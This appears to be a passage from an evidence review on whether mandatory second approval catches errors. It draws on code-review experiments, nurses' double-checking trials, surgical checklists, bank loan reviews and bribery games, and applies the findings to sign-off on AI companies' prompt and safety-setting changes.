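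| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Less familiar flaw | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Many participants also missed the ordinary bug; 76 of the 146 (52%) found it. Several who found the security flaw after the warning said they had been checking for correct behaviour or good programming practice and hadn't thought about security. Reminding people to look for a problem works best if they already know what it looks like. After the warning, nearly half of those who had missed SQL injection found it, but only about one in eight of those who had missed the less familiar flaw did.

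These rates make a large difference to the number of incidents. In the earlier example, 20 of a company's 1,000 changes a year were faulty. If its reviewers caught 65% of the faults, 7 would get through, compared with about 16 if they caught 21%. Adding a reviewer wouldn't raise the catch rate from 21% to 65%. Two people working independently, each with a 21% chance of spotting a flaw, will both miss it 62% of the time, so a two-reviewer rule such as Amazon's could still let most unfamiliar flaws through.

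The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, reading code they had never seen. Colleagues on the same team might do better, though they also have deadlines. For an AI company, the experiment suggests asking reviewers a specific question. Someone who checks whether a prompt edit is clear and well written could easily overlook a weakened refusal rule. A question on the review form about which requests the model might now answer differently would direct attention to that risk, though the reviewer would still need to know how models tend to respond.

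### Why configuration needs more than a reader

A faulty setting can be harder to spot than faulty code, because the changed line may contain a single number whose safety depends on the system that uses it. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that wrong settings contribute to 16% of incidents in Facebook's live systems. These include a March 2019 outage of Facebook and Instagram that was then the worst in their history.

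This share alone can't show whether reviewing settings works, even if engineers had reviewed every change. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, and wrong settings cause 160 of them. Its reviewers might be catching no faulty settings or 90% of them, and the share would be 16% in either case. But if they catch 90%, abolishing review would raise the number of configuration incidents from 160 to 1,600 and their share to 66%. The share also depends on how many incidents have other causes. If the company halved its hardware failures, wrong settings would cause a larger share of the remaining incidents, even with no change to its reviews.

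An incident rate is more informative than a share of incidents. In *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, Meza (2018) divided seven years of Facebook's network incidents by the number of network devices in use. The equivalent for settings would be incidents per change, with and without review.

Automatic checks can catch some errors that a reader would miss, but developers often add them late. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,178 changes to how four open-source cloud systems handle their settings. Developers had added most of their checks on settings only after a failure or performance problem. More than half of these late checks were basic, such as checking that a value was present and within the allowed range. Developers mentioned systematic testing in only 28% of changes to default values.

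Suppose a filter blocks any answer with a risk score above 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An employee who means to raise the threshold to 0.75 types 7.5 instead, which turns the filter off. A program can reject that value every time, while a tired reviewer might miss the misplaced decimal point. But neither can tell from the number alone whether 0.75 would let through too many harmful answers. To find out, the company has to run the filter on test cases or release the change to a few users first and watch the results. The reviewer's job is then to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the results justify the change.

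### When the number of changes doubles

AI tools have made it much quicker to write changes but have not given reviewers more time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. Ten months later the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

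The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with human comments still rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

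Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But as the company cut back human review, automated AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if nothing had replaced the human reviewers. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents, since staff reverse only the faults they notice. And although the share of reversals fell slightly, the number per developer rose by about 40% as the total number of pull requests grew.

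Public code from AI developers shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their pull requests already received less review than others' before AI agents were in use, so the tools seem to have widened an existing gap.

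AI may also weaken the usual practice of checking newcomers' code most closely. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests written with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These public repositories don't show how AI companies review changes to their internal safety settings, where the rules may be much stricter.

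### Approval fatigue and permission requests

People who receive many requests, nearly all of them harmless, may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. That fits approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the extra changes may have been sound, and the researchers did not plant faults to test whether reviewers were missing more of them.

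AI coding assistants put their users in a similar position. An assistant such as Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and will rarely see a reason to read more carefully. A high approval rate is as hard to interpret as it was for the UK firms' boards, because it could mean that the assistant behaves well or that the user has stopped looking. The user also asked for the work and wants it finished, so their permission is a weaker safeguard than approval from a second engineer.

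One remedy is to ask for approval less often. An assistant could read files in a project freely but request permission to delete them, so the user would make fewer decisions, each with more at stake. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer check.

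## Hospitals: nurses' double checks and compulsory surgical checklists

Hospitals offer firmer evidence than code review, where controlled experiments comparing review with no review are rare. Nurses often have to ask a colleague to check a drug before they give it, and researchers have tested whether this catches more errors. The rule resembles mandatory sign-off because the nurse who prepared the dose can't go ahead alone, but a dose is easier to check than a prompt edit.

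### A randomised trial of double-checking

Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University, and colleagues published the most direct test in March 2026. They compared single-checking with independent double-checking, in which each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details without seeing or hearing the other's answer. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair used both methods, on sets of medications in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and the sets of medications. Because the same nurses used both methods, differences in skill between groups can't explain the result.

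The nurses gave 1,160 simulated doses and had 640 chances to detect an error. The table shows the share they detected.

| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Double-checking cut the share of missed errors by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. After adjustment for other factors, the detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), so the true gain could be very small. Double-checking also added about five minutes per set of medications.

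The whole gain came from experienced nurses, who missed less than half as many errors when they double-checked as when they checked alone. Early-career nurses did slightly worse in pairs, though this could be chance. They were better than experienced nurses at checking alone, a difference Westbrook (2026) describes as significant in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, so they had less room to improve. Newer nurses may follow each step more deliberately, while experienced ones rely on habit. If something similar happens with software, a senior engineer isn't necessarily the safest person to approve a change alone.

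The detection rates are probably too high to apply to an AI company. The trial had about 55 chances to find an error for every 100 doses, so the nurses would soon have learned to expect errors. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, according to research on cancer and baggage screening reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). An approver at an AI company might see only one faulty prompt edit in every 50. Airports address this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Planting faulty edits could likewise keep a company's approvers alert.

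### How much a second checker should add

If two nurses each miss 33.7% of errors independently, both will miss 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), so the pair should catch 88.6%. In the trial, pairs caught 77.7%. This suggests that the second nurse missed about two-thirds of the errors that the first had missed (22.3 ÷ 33.7), about twice the rate for a nurse working alone.

The comparison assumes that the trial counted an error as detected if either nurse noticed it. If both had to agree, some of the shortfall could come from errors that one nurse spotted and the other dismissed. This happened in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), a simulation with US emergency and intensive care nurses. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

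Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have standard formulas for checkers who are not fully independent (Swain and Guttmann, 1980, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*). The formulas use N, the chance that the second person would miss an error if working alone, to calculate the chance that this person misses an error the first has already missed. The right-hand columns show the results for the nurses, with N = 0.337.

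| Dependence | Formula | Second nurse misses it too | Pair detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

For high dependence, the formula sets the chance that the second nurse misses an error the first has missed at the midpoint between N and 1. This is (1 + 0.337) ÷ 2 = 0.669, so both nurses miss an error 0.337 × 0.669 = 22.5% of the time. That almost exactly matches the trial, but it may be a coincidence, because the five dependence levels are convenient steps on a continuous scale. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, propose revising the equations to fit experiments.

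Dependence matters even more when each reviewer rarely misses a fault. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of faults would let 1 in 10,000 through. With high dependence, they would let through about 1 in 200, only half as many as one reviewer alone. A company that multiplies its reviewers' individual miss rates could underestimate the share of faults that get through by a factor of fifty.

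### Why two people miss the same error

Some errors are hard for any nurse to catch. Suppose each nurse misses 5% of the easier half of the planted errors and 62% of the harder half. Each then misses 33.5% overall, about the same as in the trial. Even if two nurses work carefully and without conferring, they will together catch about 81% of the errors, compared with 89% if every error were equally hard. Most of the shortfall in the trial could have arisen this way, without either nurse trying less hard.

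The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, draws a related distinction in *Independent Double Checks*. If one person makes a mental slip, such as miscalculating a dose, a second person doing the same sum is unlikely to repeat it. But something in their surroundings, such as a confusing label, can easily mislead both. Many faults in prompts seem closer to the confusing label. One example is the fault in Claude Code's brevity line, which weeks of clean test results had hidden.

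Social loafing could also explain some of the shortfall. To test for it, the trial compared each nurse's detection rate when checking alone with the same nurse's rate as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when alone. If they found 73% of errors alone, they found about 58% as first checkers, and the second check made up some but not all of the difference.

Westbrook's article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". Pairs detected more errors overall than nurses checking alone, so the 10% appears to describe how well each nurse performed within a pair. If both nurses' detection rates fell by a tenth, from 66.3% to about 60%, and their misses were otherwise independent, the pair would still catch about 84% of errors. On this rough estimate, social loafing explains a little under half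 of the gap between the 88.6% expected from two independent checks and the 77.7% that pairs detected. Errors that are hard for everyone could explain much of the rest.

Cymek's experiments suggest that social loafing may not be inevitable. Participants searched blurred images for a rare letter, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. In the first experiment, no inspector saw a partner's answers. Team members individually searched for as long as solo inspectors and found at least as many targets. Solo inspectors found 40% of targets and teams found 71%, more than the 64% expected from two solo inspectors whose misses were independent.

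In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought a partner had made. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, so the gap may be due as much to first inspectors taking more care, knowing a colleague would see their work, as to second inspectors taking less. Both kinds of team still found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms.

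Each group had only about 20 people, so these experiments could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. The participants also had a single task and didn't know their partners. In an earlier study where people had several tasks at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results cut their effort considerably. Nurses on a ward and engineers with a queue of pull requests work in conditions more like those in the earlier study. An AI company could hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second reviewer has submitted one, but the second reviewer would still know that the author thinks the change is sound.

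### What nurses do on busy wards

A check can also lose its independence when the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by holding up a syringe and naming the drug and dose. In such a "primed" check, the second nurse tends to see what the first described, an effect called confirmation bias. Most pull requests prime reviewers in the same way, because the author's description tells them what the change does before they read it.

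Before the trial, trained observers from Westbrook's team had followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

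Nurses independently checked only 36 of those 3,563 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. A manager looking only at signatures would have concluded that nearly all nurses followed the rule, although they almost never did the independent check it required.

| Rule for the drug | Errors per 100 double-checked doses | Errors per 100 other doses |
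|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 |

Most of these errors were less alarming than the rates suggest, because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Where the hospital required a double check, doing one made no detectable difference to the number or potential severity of errors. The estimate is imprecise because so few of these doses went unchecked, and it is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

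When checks were optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Hardly any of these checks were independent either, so priming alone can't explain why the required checks did so little. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure and then listened to the answer. Those with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses were also more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking, which could itself have reduced errors. The researchers adjusted for this and a dozen other factors, but couldn't remove every difference between checked and unchecked doses. The drugs with optional checks also carried less risk, so an optional rule might work less well for dangerous drugs.

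A simulation of railway control gives more direct evidence that independent checking helps. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also better at matching one piece of information against another than at tasks that required analysis. Comparing a drug label with a prescription is a matching task, whereas judging how a model will respond to a reworded refusal rule takes analysis, so the results from hospitals may overstate the benefit of sign-off on AI settings.

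Even if independent double checks help, nurses rarely do them, partly because many don't see independence as the point. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Time is another obstacle. Each second check in Sydney took an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second checks its researchers observed "largely performative".

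The Sydney hospital's electronic system required both nurses to log in to record a double check, and the odds that they would do one were 28% lower than with paper charts. Software that blocks unapproved changes would prevent skipped checks, but it would not stop an approver from approving a change after hearing its author's summary.

### The argument for fewer, better checks

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the wider evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review that Westbrook co-wrote, found 13 studies and concluded that they did not provide enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Of the only three studies it rated as good quality, one linked double-checking with significantly fewer errors, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None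 of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

ISMP replied a month later in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but rejected the conclusion that double-checking doesn't work. It pointed out that almost half of the studies measured only compliance, and that most did not separate independent from primed checks. According to ISMP, all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. ISMP also counted both good-quality studies that looked at errors as favourable, whereas the review counted one.

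Part of that disagreement may come from the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, which had a clear result for one error and an uncertain result for another. All of the pairs assigned to double-check noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those assigned to single-check. A dose that was wrong for the patient's weight was harder to catch, and 7 of 21 double-checking pairs noticed it, compared with 2 of 22 single-checking pairs. If double-checking had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Double-checking may well have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs using it still missed the dose error.

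Older studies are inconclusive. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, describe a 46-week trial in an Australian geriatric hospital. One ward started with one nurse checking medicines and another started with two, and they swapped halfway through. A third ward always used two. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours per 1,000 medications, so preventing each error took about 20 hours of extra nursing time. But these error rates are hundreds of times lower than those that observers recorded in Sydney. Part of the gap must come from how the two studies counted errors, and the geriatric trial probably missed most of the minor ones.

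Another hospital in the same review recorded five errors in the seven months before it switched from double to single checks, and four in a similar period afterwards. These numbers are too small to show whether either policy is safer.

ISMP's case for double-checking relies partly on high detection rates from pharmacies. Its guidance cites two studies in which checkers caught 95% of errors, and calculates that a second check could reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. Other studies in the guidance's table found much lower detection rates, including 58% for errors during anaesthesia. At that rate, a second check would reduce the error rate from 10% to 4.2%, which is still useful but leaves more than eight times as many errors as ISMP's calculation. Pharmacies often separate the two checks in time and place, so their results may not apply to two nurses at a bedside.

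ISMP suggests reserving double checks for tasks such as giving chemotherapy or intravenous insulin, and advises against requiring them for all high-risk drugs or all children. A hospital should first decide which error it wants to catch. A barcode scanner is more reliable than a second nurse for matching a drug to a patient, for example, while a person may be better at noticing that someone has connected the wrong tube. ISMP describes a cancer service where several people and a computer might all recalculate a patient's body surface area, while nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. An AI company could make the same mistake if three people read the wording of every prompt edit and none tested the edit with the tools the model uses.

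Telling checkers exactly what to look for can help them catch many more errors of that kind. Alsulami and colleagues describe a simulation in which ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with an old checklist and with a new one that specifically asked them to confirm the patient's identity. They caught 16 of 20 identity errors with the new list and 3 of 20 with the old one, but they were no better at finding pump programming errors. Similarly, the warning in the code review experiment helped mainly with a well-known security flaw.

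Westbrook leads a coalition working to get hospitals to stop requiring double checks and leave the choice to nurses. Her article cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. This is some of the most direct evidence on removing a compulsory check, but one unit would have too few serious drug errors to reveal a small increase in risk.

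A British study may provide better evidence. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to remove routine double checks in six hospital services across three NHS trusts. The electronic system will no longer require a second signature for the affected medicines. Newly qualified and temporary staff can instead ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation. The 12-month study will test whether the change is workable before a full randomised trial. According to the protocol, hospitals also use double checks to stop staff stealing controlled drugs. A second signature could deter theft even if it caught no dosing mistakes, so removing it might lose a benefit that the error data don't measure.

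### Making surgical checklists compulsory

The Sydney study compared required checks on dangerous drugs with optional checks on safer ones, so it can't separate the effect of making checks compulsory from the effect of the drugs. Research on surgical checklists comes closer to isolating that effect, because hospitals have introduced much the same checklist both voluntarily and under a government requirement.

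The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counts the instruments. Nobody outside the team has to approve the operation. The studies therefore show what happens when an organisation makes a safety routine compulsory, but provide little evidence on whether a second approver catches errors.

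Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The hospitals ranged from a large one in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Haynes and another group of colleagues (2017) studied a voluntary programme in South Carolina that helped hospitals train their staff and adapt the checklist. They compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others in the state.

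| Setting | How hospitals adopted the checklist | Patients or operations | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | As part of a research project | 3,733 before; 3,955 after | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Under a provincial requirement | 109,341 before; 106,370 after | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, completed programme | Voluntarily, with support | 14 hospitals | 3.38% (2010) | 2.84% (2013) |
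| South Carolina, other hospitals | Did not complete the programme | 44 hospitals | 3.50% (2010) | 3.71% (2013) |

The death rates differ so much between places partly because the studies covered different mixes of operations, so only the change within each row is informative.

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by almost half and complications fell from 11% to 7% of patients. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The checklist also probably wasn't the only cause, because the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems too small an improvement to explain the fall in deaths.

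Ontario's fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed. Sceptics took this as evidence that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefits of checklists. In an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a US surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued instead that the checklist probably failed because staff weren't really using it. The very high compliance figures came from the hospitals' own reports, and a team can tick every box without stopping to talk. He also thought three months was too short for teams to change how they worked.

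The Sydney observations make Leape's account plausible, since nurses there recorded thousands of double checks that did not follow the policy. But his argument is hard to disprove if whether a checklist was used properly is judged by whether it worked. To test it, researchers would need to watch operations in Ontario and see whether patients did better where teams used the list properly. Urbach and colleagues also measured the effect of a government requiring checklists across a whole health system, and if such a requirement usually leads to box-ticking, the box-ticking is part of that effect.

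South Carolina's results support the view that checklists can work when hospitals choose them and receive help. Before the programme, death rates at the 14 hospitals that finished it had followed a similar trend to those at the other hospitals. The rates then diverged, leaving a difference of 22% after adjustment. But the other hospitals included some that had started the programme and given up. Those that finished may have had better managers or more committed staff, who could have reduced deaths in other ways at the same time.

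The results from Ontario and South Carolina are also closer than they first appear. Ontario's confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This excludes the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals, but only just excludes an effect as large as South Carolina's. The Ontario requirement could have saved a meaningful number of lives even though the study could not confirm it.

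None of these studies compared compulsory and voluntary use with the same training and support, so they can't show that compulsion itself weakened the checklist. Ontario and South Carolina differed in whether hospitals had a choice, but also in how much help hospitals received and how long researchers followed them. A company running a randomised trial of sign-off could separate these factors by giving all teams the same training. It would also need to observe the reviews, for example by recording whether approvers opened the test results, because approvers can complete the form without reading the change.

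## Banks and bribery experiments: second approvals where people have reasons to cut corners

Unlike nurses, who rarely gain from giving the wrong dose, loan officers can gain from a bad loan, because many banks pay them for loan volume and the borrower may not default until much later. Banks therefore offer evidence on how a second approval works when the person making a proposal has a reason to play down its risks. A team that wants to release an AI product on time may be in a similar position if a safety setting would delay the release, though the evidence from banks applies there only by analogy.

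### A line between reviewed and unreviewed mortgages

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered details such as the applicant's income and debts and the home's value. The bank's software then calculated a credit rating and the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If both figures were within fixed limits, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise, a risk manager also had to approve it. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by email or phone, and usually decided within a day or two.

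The bank sent its riskier applications for review, much as firms send their most complicated technology changes to approval boards. A simple comparison of default rates therefore isn't a fair test of whether these reviews helped. Within two years, 3.18% of reviewed loans had defaulted, compared with 2.81% of the others.

Berg used two comparisons to get around this. One compared loans just either side of the threshold. From May 2009, applicants who wanted to borrow 90–100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if their rating was 6, but not if it was 5. Applicants with these two ratings were very similar, and bank staff told Berg that the threshold did not affect prices or anything else apart from the review. A sudden drop in the default rate at the threshold would therefore likely be due to the review.

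The other comparison used loans from before and after May 2009. Until then, the bank reviewed only loans larger than the home's value, so neither group needed approval. Berg compared the fall in defaults among loans that became subject to review with the fall among loans whose treatment stayed the same. This allows for the improving economy, which reduced defaults everywhere. The table shows default rates for loans of 90–100% of the home's value.

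| Application date | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 | 9.36% (no review) | 14.15% (no review) |
| From May 2009 | 4.36% (no review) | 2.54% (reviewed) |

After the change, the reviewed loans defaulted 42% less often than slightly safer loans that nobody had reviewed. The real effect was probably larger, because before the change borrowers rated 6 had defaulted about 1.5 times as often as those rated 5. If that ratio had continued, about 6.6% of borrowers rated 6 would have defaulted. The actual rate was 2.54%, or 61% lower. Berg's full analysis, which used more loans and adjusted for differences between borrowers, estimated that the odds of default fell by about 60% in the before-and-after comparison and slightly more at the threshold.

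### Loan officers who changed the inputs

A loan officer who wanted to avoid a review could alter an applicant's details to lower the rating from 6 to 5. If officers did this with their worst applications, the unreviewed loans would include more bad ones, making the risk managers look more effective than they were.

The bank's system kept every set of details that officers entered, so Berg could see each application's first rating. Sorting the loans by that rating reduced the estimated effect of review only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, but the result became less certain. If review made no difference, an effect that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. This test also can't detect officers who adjusted the figures before first entering them.

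An AI company that requires sign-off only above a certain risk score would create the same temptation. Someone editing a prompt could reword the description of the edit until its score fell below the threshold. The company could at least look for this if it kept the first version of every submission, as the bank did.

### Same information, different incentives

Berg's explanation is that the bank gave the two approvers opposing interests. It paid loan officers according to how much they lent and risk managers a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management rather than the loan officers.

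In slides about the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else, and the Church rarely rejected a candidate, but expecting an opponent kept the candidate's supporters careful. The bank's risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, so much of their effect may also have come before applications reached them.

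The paper describes some of their decisions. They rejected an application from a couple in their mid-forties who had no savings to put in and wanted to buy an old house without budgeting for repairs, a cost the loan officer had a reason to overlook. They also rejected an application that counted the same rental income twice. The double counting could have been an honest mistake, so a reviewer with opposing interests may catch those too.

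Berg tested two other explanations. If risk managers helped because they were more experienced, they should have made the most difference to the work of inexperienced loan officers, but they didn't. If loan officers had been going easy on people they knew, risk managers should have made more difference to loans for the bank's existing customers, but they didn't do that either. These tests make the incentive explanation more likely but don't prove it. All the risk managers were paid the same way, so nobody knows how well they would have done with a bonus for volume. Their distance from the applicants, or their practice at judging risky loans, may also have helped.

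Other research confirms that pay affects how people judge risk. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that experimented with paying loan officers for volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no riskier on paper. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) found in an experiment that experienced loan officers rated the same loans as less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. Someone with a bonus at stake may therefore sincerely believe that a risky proposal is safe, and a reviewer with the same bonus could easily agree.

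### The cost of turning business away

About 43% of unreviewed applications became loans, compared with 28% of reviewed ones. Rejections probably explain only part of this gap. If risk managers had rejected a fifth of applications and the rest had become loans at the usual rate, the share would have fallen only to about 34%. The reviewed applicants were also younger and in a weaker financial position, and some may have gone to another bank.

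Suppose that review caused the whole gap and halved the default rate. Out of 100 loans that the bank would have made without review, 5 would default. With review, it would make 67 loans, of which 1.7 would default. The bank would avoid 3.3 defaults by making 33 fewer loans, losing about nine sound loans for every default it prevented.

Berg argues that this was still worthwhile. On these assumptions, 10% of the lost loans would have defaulted within two years, or about 5% a year, while the bank's profit margin was around 1% a year. (The paper gives 15% over two years, but its own formula produces 10%.) This comparison overstates the case, because a bank can sell the home after a default. This bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on loans that needed review, so its expected loss on these loans would have been about 1.5% a year, slightly above the margin.

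An AI company may find this tradeoff easier to accept, because the author of a refused prompt edit can usually revise it and try again, whereas a refused borrower may go elsewhere. But an approver who is blamed for incidents and gets no credit for useful changes has a reason to refuse almost everything. The bank limited this problem because its risk managers were implicitly expected to accept a certain share of applications. An AI company could instead record what each refusal delayed and review some of the refusals later.

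### When authors inflate what the approver sees

A second approver with opposing interests does not always help. Brown, Schaller and colleagues examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (2015). Software scored each firm's accounts, and a loan officer answered seven questions about the firm, such as the quality of its management. The score and answers were combined into a rating from 1 to 8, which the loan officer could override by filing a report with reasons. Just over three-quarters of the ratings then needed approval from a credit officer, who could change them. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings would need approval.

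For firms with similar accounts, loan officers proposed ratings that were 0.2 notches higher on average when they expected a credit officer to check them. Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the added notches. They hardly ever corrected generous answers to the seven questions, but were more likely to correct overrides. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this, because they inflated the answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

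Economists call harm of this kind a hidden cost of control. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) suggesting that people make less effort when they feel controlled. Brown and colleagues found no sign of reduced effort, since loan officers who expected a check used their own judgement just as often as those who didn't, though more generously.

The checks also don't seem to have made the ratings more accurate. At the two banks that provided data on defaults, firms that loan officers had marked up were less likely to default than their accounts alone suggested, so the officers knew something useful. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with defaults, even though the banks did not reward credit officers for lending more. The data included only 161 defaults, which may be too few to reveal a modest benefit.

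Three of the banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings and two almost never did, so much of the evidence for inflation comes from comparing banks that may have differed in other ways. At the only bank with plenty of ratings both with and without required approval, the gap was about half as large after adjustment for loan officers' experience, and could have been due to chance.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Berg counted defaults after risk managers had refused some of the loans, while Brown and colleagues asked whether credit officers' corrections improved the ratings. The evidence under review also differed. A risk manager in another city can check the income statement and valuation in a mortgage file, but a small firm's rating depends more on the loan officer's impression of its owner, which a distant reviewer can't verify.

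A form on which authors rate their own prompt edits as low, medium or high risk would work much like the seven questions. Authors would soon learn which answers went through without comment. A reviewer who receives the full test results, or reruns the tests, is more like Berg's risk managers.

### Two officials and a bribe

In both sets of banks, the second approver gained little or nothing when a loan went ahead. Economists have used bribery games to study what happens when the second approver shares the gains.

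Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a bribery game for money at the University of Munich. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money then chose whether to return the favour. Doing so cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned a favour could hope for more bribes later.

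In some groups a single official decided, and in others two officials had to agree. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 42% of the time when the officials split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount. If two officials each agreed to a deal 25% of the time, independently, both would agree only about 6% of the time.

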